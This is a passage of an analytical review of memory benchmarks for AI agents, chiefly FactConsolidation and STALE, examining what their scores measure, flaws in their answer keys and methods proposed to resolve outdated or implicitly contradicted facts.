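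Results from two smaller models fit this explanation. GPT-4.1-mini, which can read a million tokens, beat GPT-4o-mini on single-hop questions by 82% to 63% at 32,000 tokens and by 72% to 58% at 64,000, but lost by 36% to 45% at 262,000. At that length, GPT-4o-mini's 128,000-token window excluded the older half of the history, where superseded statements are more common, while GPT-4.1-mini still had the full history. GPT-4.1-mini may instead have performed worse because of the amount of text, and the two explanations can't be separated using the published scores. Either way, some of GPT-4o-mini's correct answers probably involved no revision.

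### Why the multi-hop scores are so low

GPT-4o scored 5% on multi-hop questions, much lower than its single-hop score of 60% would suggest if the steps were independent. At 60% per step, it would get two steps right 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), three steps 22% and four steps 13%. With equal numbers of each chain length, as in the popular *MQuAKE* subset, the average would be about 24%.

The same calculation for other results shows where the gap is largest:

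| Model | History (tokens) | Single-hop score | Prediction for 2, 3 and 4 hops | Actual multi-hop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6,000 | 92% | 85%, 78%, 72% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 32,000 | 88% | 77%, 68%, 60% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 64,000 | 85% | 72%, 61%, 52% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 262,000 | 60% | 36%, 22%, 13% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 6,000 | 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 32,000 | 61% | 37%, 23%, 14% | 14% |
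| GPT-5-mini | 262,000 | 78% | 61%, 47%, 37% | 28% |

If anything, these predictions should be too low, because some links in a chain have only one value, like James Watt's employer in the illustration. Those steps should be easier than steps that require choosing between two values.

GPT-4o most likely falls short because it has to follow the whole chain without writing down any intermediate steps. It doesn't reason privately before answering, the prompt forbids any words besides the answer, and the limit is ten tokens. The two models that do reason first, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, come much closer to their predicted scores, but they differ from GPT-4o in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive. A better test would let GPT-4o write out its steps and mark only the final answer.

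Text dropped from the context window explains less of GPT-4o's shortfall. The model scored 13% on the 64,000-token history, which fits within its 128,000-token limit, when the prediction was between 52% and 72%. The limit must have hurt it on the longest history, because a chain breaks if any one of its facts is missing from the window.

Agents that use retrieval may also miss the statement about Beijing in a single search, because the question about WALL-E's creator mentions neither James Watt nor the University of Glasgow. BM25 scores 56% on questions about several documents, but Hu and colleagues count a multi-hop question as retrieval only if one query can reach the information it needs. One query isn't guaranteed to be enough for FactConsolidation's chains.

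Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. Zhong and colleagues audited *MQuAKE* and found that when a tester applies many edits at once, an edit in one case can change a fact that another case treats as unchanged. This affects 14 cases when 100 are active, 265 when 1,000 are, and 998 when all 3,000 are. In another 672 cases, all three versions of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, one asks for Albert Mohler's religion when it should ask for his employer's.

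FactConsolidation puts many edits into one list, so it could have inherited both problems. If it did, the interference would get worse as the history gets longer, and errors in the answer key would account for some of the apparent effect of length. Zhong and colleagues didn't audit FactConsolidation. *MQuAKE*'s developers corrected the 3,000-case subset for conflicting facts in September 2024, but Hu and colleagues don't specify which version they used. Even if a third of the reference answers were wrong, GPT-4o's expected score would fall only from about 24% to 16%, three times its actual score.

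With the 6,000-token history, GPT-4o gave the current value for 92% of single facts but still failed 72% of the multi-hop questions, which chain facts together. A low multi-hop score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has kept its old beliefs. To tell whether an agent failed to revise its beliefs or failed to reason, a test would need to ask about each fact in a chain separately and include chains in which no fact had changed.

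### What the reviewers asked

Hu and colleagues published the benchmark at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. Four reviewers rated the paper 4, 6, 6 and 8, where 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it. The reviewer who called the task "boutique" gave the 4. The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, considered the task "somewhat artificial with synthetic serial numbers" and its practical motivation unclear. The area chair thought Hu and colleagues had justified the task reasonably but had not resolved the "boutique" objection.

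The serial numbers are easy to defend, since timestamps on real messages serve the same purpose. It is less realistic that the agent is told which statement to believe, and that the newer statement always counts as correct even though it is false in the real world.

Hu and colleagues replied that a controlled, synthetic setting isolates the skill from other factors and allows fair comparisons. The setting does make comparisons easier to repeat, but it only partly isolates the skill, because the updates conflict with the model's general knowledge and the multi-hop questions also require demanding reasoning.

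The published paper also calls o4-mini's performance on the 6,000-token version near-perfect and concludes that the low scores on long histories come from the agents' limitations rather than from flaws in the task. "Near-perfect" fits o4-mini's 100% on single-hop questions better than its 80% on multi-hop ones. The results show that most of the short version's questions can be answered, but they can't rule out flaws that appear only when the list contains many more edits.

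Another reviewer pointed out that small changes to the prompt could shift the results, and asked for a test of different overwriting rules. Hu and colleagues ran one with GPT-4.1-mini on the longest history:

| Instruction | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 36% | 5% |
| Always prefer the later fact | 40% | 4% |
| Prefer the later fact only if it explicitly negates the earlier one | 28% | 4% |

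They concluded that prompting alone can't solve the problem and that agents need purpose-built memory mechanisms. The experiment is too small to support that. It used one model and two new instructions, the first of which mostly repeats a rule already in the original prompt. The gain from 36% to 40% is four questions, which could easily be chance. Neither instruction gave the model more room to reason, which may be what it lacked on multi-hop questions.

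The drop to 28% in the third row may show the model partly obeying the cautious rule. FactConsolidation's new statements don't normally say that an earlier one was wrong. For example, "The creator of WALL-E is James Watt" gives another value without mentioning Stanton. A model that followed the rule to the letter would keep the old value nearly every time and score close to zero, because the answer key still has the new one. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that the rule increased the model's "cognitive load" or made it reluctant to accept valid updates.

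### From conflict resolution to selective forgetting

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, called the skill "conflict resolution". By the ICLR reviews that autumn, the name had changed to "selective forgetting", although one reviewer's summary used both. The test hardly changed. Both versions used the same kind of edit pairs and questions, and GPT-4o scored 60% and 5% in both.

The definition changed slightly between versions. The first version described contradictions between "existing knowledge" and new information, and the published version replaced "existing knowledge" with "out of date knowledge". The new wording implies that the older belief is wrong, which the first version left open. This matches the task's rule but excludes cases where the agent should reject the newer statement.

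Hu and colleagues connect the new name to psychology. They cite research on interference, in which competing memories make the right one harder to recall, and on how the brain suppresses those competing memories during recall. Forgetting in this sense doesn't require erasing anything, so the task could fairly claim to test it. For example, an agent that reads both statements about WALL-E and answers "James Watt" has suppressed the competing statement.

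In their replies to the reviewers, however, Hu and colleagues made the stronger claim that earlier work on knowledge updating was about overwriting old facts with new ones, while theirs emphasises "the explicit removal of non-essential information" to free up space. But FactConsolidation marks only answers, so it doesn't measure removal. In fact, the method given in the prompt, comparing serial numbers, works only if the agent still has both conflicting statements.

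The results don't suggest that forgetting is necessary either, so "conflict resolution" was the more accurate name. GPT-5-mini, which has the best scores, kept the entire history in its 400,000-token window, including every superseded fact. GPT-4o lost about half of the history, but it lost the oldest text, whether or not anything had replaced it.

Asking an agent for a fact, the usual way to test whether it has forgotten it, wouldn't work with FactConsolidation, because the superseded values are true. If a tester asked who WALL-E's creator was before James Watt, most language models would answer "Andrew Stanton" from their training, even if the agent had deleted statement 14 from its store.

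## Later experiments on what FactConsolidation scores measure

A wrong answer on FactConsolidation can mean that an agent never found the newer statement, or that it found the statement but still gave the old value. Hu and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these causes. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) separated them by controlling which statements the model saw.

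### Reading the new fact and giving the old one

Poikarayil and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on the shortest history, which has 455 statements and 100 single-hop questions. For each question, they used BM25 to rank the individual statements, added the best matches to the prompt until they reached a token limit, and then put those statements back in their original order.

| Token limit | Average number of statements | All 100 questions | 74 questions with an older conflicting value | 26 questions without one |
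|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 45% | 26% | 100% |
| 128 | 9 | 40% | 20% | 96% |
| 256 | 17 | 36% | 16% | 92% |
| 512 | 34 | 32% | 12% | 88% |

The newest statement was in the prompt for every question at every limit, so the drop from 45% to 32% can't be a retrieval failure. If a question had an older statement, that was always in the prompt too, so the extra text made the model worse at resolving a conflict that was already there.

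A second experiment kept the amount of text constant. It used two prompts of four statements for each of the 74 questions with an older value. One contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the superseded statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. Both included an instruction that higher-numbered statements replace lower ones.

In one case, the history first correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, then later names Thomas Kyd, an Elizabethan playwright. Qwen2.5-7B answered "Thomas Kyd", as the benchmark requires, when given the unrelated statements, but answered "Pierre Beaumarchais" when the old statement was added, even though the line about Kyd was still in the prompt.

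Across the 74 questions, that single substitution cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 100% to 44.6%. Qwen3-14B, a larger and newer model, fell from 100% to 87.8% and also got the Figaro question wrong. By the benchmark's marking, all 50 errors that the substitution caused across the two models were stale answers.

The researchers had used the same 74 questions to develop their prompt, and both models come from one family. But *MemTxn* (2026) reports a similar effect for five models on 800 questions each. Its system changes only which versions of a fact the model can see. Compared with an ordinary embedding search, this raised F1, a score based on word overlap with the right answer, by 17 to 24 points and reduced stale answers.

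These are among the clearest failures of revision in the literature on this task, because the model had the new statement, the old one and the rule for choosing between them. The answering model made these errors, so a better memory store could prevent them only by keeping the old statement out of the prompt.

### The questions that need no revision

The last column of the table shows why the overall score is hard to interpret. For 26 of the 100 questions, the history gives only one value, so they test recall. In the 64-token condition, Qwen2.5-7B answered all 26 correctly, but only 19 of the other 74. More than half of its 45 correct answers therefore involved no conflict.

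This also changes the score that guessing would produce. An agent that found every relevant statement and picked at random between versions would get all 26 recall questions right and half of the 74 others:

26 + 74 ÷ 2 = 63

Qwen2.5-7B's 45% is well below that. The model got 19 of the 74 revision questions right, and tossing a coin for each answer would give a score that low less than once in ten thousand attempts. It was favouring the old value, which can't be seen from the overall score alone.

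The 32,000-token history has a slightly higher share of recall questions. The researchers' automatic count puts it at 37 of 100, which makes the guessing score 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 69% on this history with 64 tokens of evidence and 58% with 512. The 69% score alone does not show that the model gave the stale answer to 27 of the 63 revision questions.

To estimate roughly how many questions across the whole benchmark involve a changed fact, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote a program that looks up facts in the numbered list. They ran it once trusting the newest value of each fact and once trusting the oldest. At least 115 of the 400 single-hop questions, or 29%, depend only on facts with a single value. Guessing between the old and new values would therefore score about 64%, rather than the 50% expected if every question had two versions.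 If the share is similar in the longest history, the published scores of GPT-4o (60%), HippoRAG-v2 (54%) and BM25 (48%) are all below the guessing score. Those agents may have missed some of the statements or preferred the old ones, but the published scores don't distinguish between these causes.

The program solved 266 multi-hop questions when it trusted the newest values, but it got none of those right when it trusted the oldest. An agent that never revises can expect almost no marks on the multi-hop half, compared with more than a quarter of the marks on the single-hop half.

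Poikarayil and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-7B the 100 questions without giving it any statements. It answered 19 correctly, all of them recall questions, such as what the poet Ferdowsi is famous for (the *Shahnameh*). It got none of the 74 revision questions right, so the benchmark's false updates stop a model from answering those from training. But a model can still answer questions about unchanged facts that way, and this one could get 19 points on the shortest history without any memory.

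### Old, or just true?

Because the superseded values are true, a model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on an earlier statement or on what it learned in training. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't tell which.

The paper's appendix contains some evidence that training matters. In an earlier version of the experiment, the prompt encouraged the model to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure. Given only the newest statement, Qwen2.5-7B answered 25 of the 26 recall questions but only 28 of the 74 others, and replied "UNKNOWN" to the remaining 46. The prompt contained no conflict, so the model most likely replied "UNKNOWN" because the statements were false.

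The final prompt included an instruction to follow the statements even when they contradict ordinary knowledge, and the problem nearly disappeared. It still affected one answer. A statement in the history gives Harare as the capital of France, and the model had seen only that statement and three unrelated ones. It replied "Harare (from statement 171, replaced by a false statement) Paris", where "Paris" can only have come from training.

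Prior knowledge doesn't fully explain the result, though. Under the final prompt, the model knew just as much about Beaumarchais in both conditions, but it gave the old answer only when the old statement was present. I think the statement and the training reinforce each other, but a proper test would need two more conditions, both of which Poikarayil and colleagues suggest. One would reverse the order so that the true fact is the newer one. The other would use invented people and places, about which the model has no prior belief.

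Because of this confound, the scores may not predict how well a model updates facts about a user. A model has no prior belief about a particular user's favourite fruit, so it may accept a change to that fact more readily than a claim that France has moved its capital. *CMI-Mem* also warns that, when memory systems are compared on this benchmark, the answering model may notice a conflict and overrule the retrieved memory with its own knowledge. When this happens, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the memory system failed.

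### Errors in the marking

The benchmark's word-for-word matching causes some scoring errors. One question asks which sport has the position of flanker. The old value is "rugby union" and the new one is "rugby". Qwen2.5-7B gave the old value and was marked correct because "rugby union" contains "rugby". In another run, it was marked wrong for answering "goalie" instead of "goaltender". The Harare answer also counted as correct. Poikarayil and colleagues found only a few such cases, and correcting them would shift their scores by a point or so.

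The answer key is a bigger problem. One multi-hop question starts from Rogério Ceni, a Brazilian goalkeeper, and asks for the capital of the country where his sport began. In the edited facts, that country is India. Statement 158 gives India's capital as New Delhi, and statement 341 gives it as Grosseto. The answer is Grosseto under the benchmark's rule, but the key lists New Delhi.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that for 67 of 800 questions, their program could reach the official answer only by using a superseded statement. Sixty of these questions are multi-hop, and 34 of those come from the longest history, where they make up a third of the multi-hop questions. The researchers do not call the answers wrong, because the label depends on how their program reads the list. But the pattern is what one would expect if FactConsolidation had inherited the interfering edits that Zhong and colleagues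 found in *MQuAKE*.

An agent can lose marks on these questions for revising correctly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the answer that the newest statements imply on 17 of the 67 questions, and the benchmark marked all 17 answers wrong. Four of them were in the shortest history, where the model's multi-hop score would rise from 90% to 94% if the answer key were corrected.

### Applying the rule in code

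If models are bad at choosing between two versions, one remedy is to take the choice away from them. Reddy and Challaram did this in three steps:

1. BM25 retrieves the ten facts that best match the question.
2. A language model lists every retrieved fact about the right subject and relation, with its serial number and the answer it gives. Its instructions are to list the candidates without choosing a winner.
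3. Ordinary code returns the answer with the largest serial number, or "no answer" if the list is empty.

A model first splits a multi-hop question into single-relation steps, and the method resolves each one before starting the next. In the WALL-E example from the previous section, step one lists Andrew Stanton (14) and James Watt (1,045), and the code picks Watt. Step two searches for Watt's employer and finds the University of Glasgow. Step three lists Glasgow (861) and Beijing (1,322), and the code picks Beijing. A single search could have missed the statement about Beijing.

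To see which part of the method helped, the researchers compared three versions on single-hop questions. All three used GPT-4o-mini and the same ten retrieved facts.

| Method | 6K | 32K | 64K | 262K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 63% | 70% | 75% | 61% | 67.2% |
| Model lists candidates, then a model picks the newest | 70% | 75% | 77% | 82% | 76.0% |
| Model lists candidates, then code picks the newest | 71% | 78% | 81% | 82% | 78.0% |

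The code itself added only two points on average and nothing at the longest length. Most of the gain came from listing the candidates first. The direct version also used a different prompt and a higher temperature (more randomness in the output), so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the listing step. Once GPT-4o-mini had a clean list, it nearly always picked the larger number.

That seems to conflict with Qwen2.5-7B's failures on prompts of only four statements. The models differ, which may explain some of the conflict. The tasks also differ, because copying out candidates doesn't require the model to assert a false claim, such as that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*.

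The model probably also makes some of the choices while listing candidates. In the shortest history, 74 questions have two versions, but the model listed two or more candidates for only 48, so it had dropped a version for at least 26 questions before the code ran.

The method sets the old value aside, as a test of belief revision requires, and its use of the serial numbers follows the instructions in the benchmark's prompt. But its designers supplied the last-write-wins rule in advance, so a high score is no evidence that the system could work out for itself which statement to believe.

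Reddy and Challaram's follow-up supports this. They tried the method on 45 of LongMemEval's update questions, with dates in place of serial numbers. It got 26 right, compared with 29 for the model answering directly. One of the questions it missed asked for the user's previous status, which a rule that always returns the newest value can't answer. The rule also depends on correct grouping. Vinayaka (2026) found in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* that if a model groups different relations together, keeping only the fact with the highest serial number deletes facts that later steps need.

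The program by Pakhomov and Nijkamp goes further and uses no language model. It reads the list with 35 fixed sentence patterns, keeps the newest value of each fact and follows the links that the question mentions. It answered 80.25% of all 800 questions correctly. On the longest history it scored 88% on single-hop and 36% on multi-hop questions, more than any agent in Hu and colleagues' paper.

That a parser can do this well shows that most of the task is bookkeeping. A high score is therefore little evidence that an agent can handle harder conflicts, but a low score still indicates a real problem, because the agent failed to apply a simple rule it had just read.

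### Archiving the old value before the question

Both of these methods leave the old statements in place and deal with them when a question arrives. *MindMemOS* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a memory system from Huawei, deals with them beforehand in an offline process called dreaming.

The process starts from recently stored memories and gathers the other active memories about the same person or thing. One call to a language model checks the group for conflicts and duplicates. A second call plans how to handle them, which can mean merging entries, linking them or moving outdated ones to an archive. Searches skip archived entries, but the system keeps them with a link to what replaced them.

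Their example is about the manga artist Nobuhiro Watsuki. The older memory correctly gives *Rurouni Kenshin* as the work he is famous for, and the newer one gives *The Fairly OddParents*, an American cartoon. Before dreaming, a search returned both memories, and the model answered *Rurouni Kenshin*. Dreaming then archived the older memory. When the researchers asked again, the model received only the newer one and answered *The Fairly OddParents*.

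With GPT-4o-mini, dreaming raised average accuracy across the four history lengths from 63.5% to 73.8% on single-hop questions and from 11.8% to 18.0% on multi-hop ones. With GPT-5-mini, the single-hop average rose from 90% to 92% and the multi-hop average from 19% to 25%. The paper compares these averages with scores for Mem0 and HippoRAG-v2 that match those systems' published results on the longest history alone, so the comparison favors MindMemOS.

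The Watsuki case is close to what most people would mean by revising a belief, because the stored state changes before anyone asks and the answer changes with it. The totals are less informative. Dreaming archived about a fifth of active memories, but the researchers don't report how many of those had actually been superseded, or how many superseded memories it missed. They also removed timestamps from the retrieved text, so the model had less information for choosing between versions when both were still active.

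### Looking inside the store

FactConsolidation marks only the final answer, which can reveal little about how a memory store handles conflicts. *StateFuse* (2026) tested several designs on 282 of the benchmark's questions that contain a conflict. A log that kept everything, a store that kept only the latest value and two designs that kept conflicting values side by side all scored 97.5%. Of these four, only the two side-by-side designs showed that a conflict existed, and they did so every time.

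Some benchmarks check stored memories directly, including HaluMem (2025), whose updating task does so after new information arrives. According to *Route to Remember* (2026), HaluMem tests a system after every session instead of once at the end, and lists the memories the system should hold. A tester can then see whether an update went missing, changed the wrong entry or never reached the store, all of which might produce the same wrong answer later.

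To locate a failure, a test needs to check both the memory store and the answers. An append-only store keeps old values by design, so a check that expects them to be gone would fail a system that answers every question correctly. A store check can also miss a failure in retrieval. In Murshed's trial, Graphiti marked most outdated facts as invalid but ignored the marks when searching.

*Route to Remember* adds a test that repeats HaluMem's questions 20 to 80 sessions later to measure forgetting. The same approach could also show whether an old value comes back after an agent appears to have dropped it.

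### Scores in late 2026

The table gives some of the higher scores from later work, with GPT-5-mini's result from the original paper for comparison. All figures are percentages, and a dash means the source doesn't give a score.

| System | Single-hop, 6K | Single-hop, 262K | Multi-hop, 6K | Multi-hop, 262K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and Challaram's method with GPT-4o | 99 | 93 | – | 41 |
| Pakhomov and Nijkamp's program, no model | 100 | 88 | 95 | 36 |
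| GPT-5-mini, full history | – | 78 | – | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, full history | 100 | 77 | 83 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full history | 99 | 65 | 90 | 9 |

Single-hop questions no longer separate good systems at short lengths. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports 100% for six systems at 6K and 32K. However, its "top-10 substring scoring" seems to require only that the right answer appear somewhere in ten retrieved entries. That would measure recall, since the old value could also be in those entries.

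The two Gemini models did far better than GPT-4o on multi-hop questions with short and medium histories. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71% and GPT-4o scored 13%. Both Gemini models reason before they answer, which fits the earlier suggestion that GPT-4o struggled to follow a chain of facts without writing anything down.

Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on the 6K multi-hop questions. Their method keeps the full history but selects facts anew for each question, leaving out superseded values. The model scored 74% with this method and 51% when the superseded values were left in. Their marking is more lenient than the official marking because it also accepts an answer that is only part of the reference answer.

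At the longest length, a score of 41% on multi-hop questions is better than it looks, because an agent that followed the newest-statement rule perfectly would score only about 66%. About a third of the official answers to these questions conflict with that rule.

None of these results shows what the strongest current models can do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but chose Gemini because it was the first candidate whose projected cost fitted their budget.

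## STALE and other tests of changes that are implied but never stated

In FactConsolidation, two numbered statements give different values for the same fact, and the prompt includes a rule for choosing between them. People rarely report changes in their own lives so explicitly. A user might tell an assistant that she cycles to work every day and ask for advice on gear. Months later, she writes that she broke her leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. She doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that then plans a bike commute for her has failed to infer that her injury keeps her from riding.

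This is the opening example of *STALE*, which Chao and colleagues released in May 2026 to test implicit conflicts. In an implicit conflict, a later statement makes an earlier belief untenable without mentioning or denying it. A last-write-wins rule can't help the assistant here, because the user's only statement about commuting is the old one. The assistant has to infer from the message about the user's leg that its belief about the bicycle may no longer hold.

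### Two conditions and two types

Chao and colleagues define an implicit conflict between an old message, *m*ₒ, and a new one, *m*ₙ. The old message supports a value *v*ₒ(*a*) for some attribute *a* of the user, such as how she gets to work. Writing *W* for general knowledge about the world, the two conditions are:

- **Incompatibility:** *m*ₙ, *W* ⊨ ¬*v*ₒ(*a*). The new message and world knowledge together imply that the old value is false.
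- **No explicit invalidation:** ¬ExplicitInv(*m*ⱼ, *v*ₒ(*a*)) for every message *m*ⱼ after *m*ₒ, up to and including *m*ₙ. No message denies the old value, corrects it or marks it as out of date.

The cyclist's messages meet both conditions. People with broken legs can't ride to work, and she never writes "I no longer cycle".

In a Type I (same-attribute) conflict, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user says that he lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a Type II (propagated) conflict, the new message changes one attribute, which undermines a belief about another. The broken leg is an example, because the injury changes the user's physical condition, which affects her commute.

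In AGM terms, the message about the leg contradicts the belief about cycling only if the agent also holds a background belief that connects the two. An agent without that belief would be right, under the minimal-change requirement, to add the new fact and drop nothing. A test of implicit conflict therefore measures common sense as well as revision.

The change may also be temporary. Chao and colleagues write that the injury affects the "near-term applicability" of the cycling memory, and an agent that deleted the memory would be wrong once the leg healed.

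### The scorpion in the boot

The symbol ⊨ in the first condition stands for implication, so the old value must be false in every situation that fits the new message. One of the paper's examples of a propagated conflict doesn't meet this standard. A user says he has got used to the pace of life in Portland. Later he mentions finding a bark scorpion in his boot and blames the relentless dry heat for driving it indoors. According to Chao and colleagues, the climate and the local pests invalidate the belief that he lives in Portland.

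Bark scorpions live in the deserts of the American Southwest and Mexico, so the user is probably not in Portland when he finds one. His message is weaker evidence that he no longer lives there, because he could be on holiday, on a month-long job or at his parents' house in Phoenix.

Some made-up numbers illustrate how much weaker the inference is. Suppose that by the time of the second message, 1% of such users have moved to an area with scorpions and another 1% are visiting one, and that residents are five times as likely as visitors to send a message like this. The odds of a move are then five to one, a probability of 83%. If 2% are visiting instead, the probability drops to 71%. A careful assistant should suspect a move and check before relying on it.

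One of the benchmark's actual scenarios gives stronger evidence for a similar change. The user first mentions sealing windows against coastal damp and October frost, and later mentions sweeping red grit off stucco and checking the drip irrigation for agave plants. People don't usually do yard work on holiday, although the house could be a second home.

The marking is less strict than the definition. When the question is whether the old belief still holds, an agent passes if it shows awareness that the old information is "possibly NO LONGER VALID". An agent that answers "he may have moved" passes. That is the right result for the scorpion, but it isn't what the first condition requires.

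### Writing 400 scenarios

Chao and colleagues started from a list of 104 user attributes in ten categories, including commuting, caffeine intake and credit score. They built each scenario in six steps:

1. Qwen3.5-Plus invented a person and wrote the old message.
2. GPT-5.2 wrote a new message that conflicted with it.
3. GPT-5.2 also checked that both messages were plausible, that they really conflicted and that the conflict was implicit. Pairs that failed went back for another attempt.
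4. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote three test questions.
5. At least one member of the research team reviewed the messages and questions, then accepted, edited, relabelled or rejected them.
6. Language models expanded each message into a short chat by playing both the user and the assistant, and the researchers placed the two chats among filler from LongMemEval.

The benchmark has 200 scenarios of each type and 1,200 questions in all. Each history has 50 chats and averages about 152,000 tokens. A model screened the filler for anything that contradicted or continued the story. Another step set the questions on a date when the new situation should still apply. For example, a question about the bike commute would be dated before the cast comes off.

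For propagated conflicts, the prompt in step two asked GPT-5.2 to write as an award-winning mystery novelist who plants clues in casual dialogue that overturn an established fact "without the reader immediately realizing it". Real users mostly don't hide clues, so low scores on these scenarios may partly reflect that instruction, and agents could do better with hints that people drop by accident.

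The human review is also weaker than "expert-validated" suggests. The reviewers were experts in evaluating language models, and they saw an explanation of each conflict, which can make a connection look more obvious than it is. They were supposed to reject pairs with only a loose logical link, but Chao and colleagues don't report how often people who see only the two messages conclude that the old belief is false.

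### Three questions about one leg

The prompt for writing the test questions includes a fuller version of the cycling case. The user says that she loves her daily 10-mile ride to the office. Later she complains that her doctor wants the cast on her leg for at least six more weeks. The benchmark then probes the agent in three ways, in separate calls so that one answer can't influence another:

| Probe | Question | Passing answer | Failing answer |
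|---|---|---|---|
| State resolution | Does the user still commute by bike? | Probably not, since her leg is in a cast | Yes |
| Premise resistance | Since the user enjoys her daily bike commute, what new scenic route could she take to work tomorrow? | She can't cycle at the moment | A path along the river |
| Implicit policy adaptation | I have to be at the office tomorrow morning. What is the best way to get there? | A taxi, because of the cast | Her bike, or a vague list of options |

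Asking about one belief in several ways tests AGM's consistency requirement, which LongMemEval's single question per history can't do.

Every scenario contains a change, so none tests minimal change, which means keeping beliefs that the new information doesn't affect. The right answer to the first question, on state resolution, is always that the old belief no longer holds. An agent that replied "that may have changed" to everything would therefore get full marks on that question and probably do well on premise resistance. The third probe is harder to pass this way because the judge fails vague plans. In a control scenario, the cyclist could mention that her brother has broken his leg, and the agent should still believe that she cycles to work.

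Another problem with premise resistance is that the false premise comes in the question, which makes it the most recent information the agent has. If a real user with a leg cast asked for a scenic cycle route to work tomorrow, her assistant might reasonably conclude that the cast had come off early. An agent that goes along with the premise may have updated its belief about the leg and then deferred to the user.

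### Scores by probe and type

The table gives results for some of the systems, as percentages. In each pair, the first figure is for same-attribute conflicts and the second is for propagated conflicts.

| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
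| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 21.0 | 10.0 / 9.0 | 42.5 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem with GPT-4o-mini | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |

The plain models had the history in their context windows. GPT-4o-mini's window was too small for the full history, so the researchers removed some filler but kept both relevant chats. Claude Opus 4.6 appears only on the project's code page, *STALE and CUP-Mem*. The newest models date from early 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models at the end of 2026.

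Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change in 92% of same-attribute scenarios but resisted the false premise in only 30%. So in at least 62% of them, it answered the direct question correctly but went along with a question that assumed the opposite. In these scenarios, it failed the premise question even though it could work out what had changed.

On propagated conflicts, however, some models did better on the everyday requests than on the direct questions. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 36.5% of the requests but 21.0% of the questions, so in at least 15.5% of these scenarios its response to the request accounted for a change that its answer to the direct question missed. The same happened with GPT-5.4 in at least 8%. The direct question may be part of the reason, because someone who has cycled to work for years and will do so again in six weeks could fairly be described as still commuting by bike.

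Propagated conflicts were harder for nearly every system on every probe. To find out why, Chao and colleagues examined the attention weights of two Qwen models, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each part of the text when it processes another part. The models drew on both the old chat and the new one when processing the question, but drew only weakly on the old chat when processing the new one. This suggests that they did little to reconcile the two chats before reaching the question. When the conflict was propagated, they also drew less on the new chat when processing the question. The analysis covers at most 20 scenarios per group and doesn't show cause and effect.

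### What the judge's agreement with people covers

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite grades the answers. Chao and colleagues compared its grades with human grades on 240 responses and found 95.8% agreement. Gemini accepted two of the 133 responses that people had marked wrong and rejected eight of the 107 they had marked right. Seven of those eight were answers to everyday requests, so the policy adaptation scores are probably a little too low.

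This shows that the judge applies the marking rules much as a person would, but the answer key could still be wrong. The judge receives both messages and an explanation of why one invalidates the other, and the human markers followed the same rules. If an explanation goes beyond what the messages support, as with the scorpion, the judge and the human markers could agree and both be too strict.

### Finding the new message without using it

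LightMem did best of the existing memory systems, so Chao and colleagues examined its stored and retrieved memories. For direct questions, the 20 memories it retrieved included the new evidence in 77.5% of scenarios, but it still gave a failing answer in 56.1% of those. Combined with its overall pass rate of 37%, these figures imply that LightMem had retrieved the new evidence in about 69% of its failures on direct questions.

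For direct questions, the old memory ranked first in the search results 88.2% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the new evidence. For everyday requests, which don't mention the old belief, the old memory ranked first only 25.5% of the time. Yet LightMem failed 78.6% of the requests for which it had retrieved the new evidence, so better ranking alone would probably not fix these failures.

LightMem compares new memories with similar old ones, so it could have dealt with the conflict when the new message arrived. The relevant old memory was among the three closest in 60.5% of scenarios, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those for an update. It therefore caught the conflict at this stage in about 2% of scenarios.

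In one scenario, a user who had long lived in Seattle mentioned arranging utilities at a new place in Austin. When asked directly, the agent answered that he had moved to Austin. But when asked for neighbourhood resources as if he still lived in Seattle, the agent began its answer with advice about Seattle. The old memory had ranked first in retrieval, and the best Austin memory tenth.

### CUPMEM

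Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, to resolve conflicts before anyone asks a question. It sorts memories into slots, such as "current commute mode" and "functional limitation", within ten areas of life. When the cyclist mentions her cast, CUPMEM works in three stages:

1. It records the injury under health and mobility.
2. It predicts which other areas the injury could affect, such as transport, and looks there for memories that may no longer hold.
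3. A language model decides what to do with each of those memories. It can keep the memory, replace it, archive it as stale or mark the current value as unknown.

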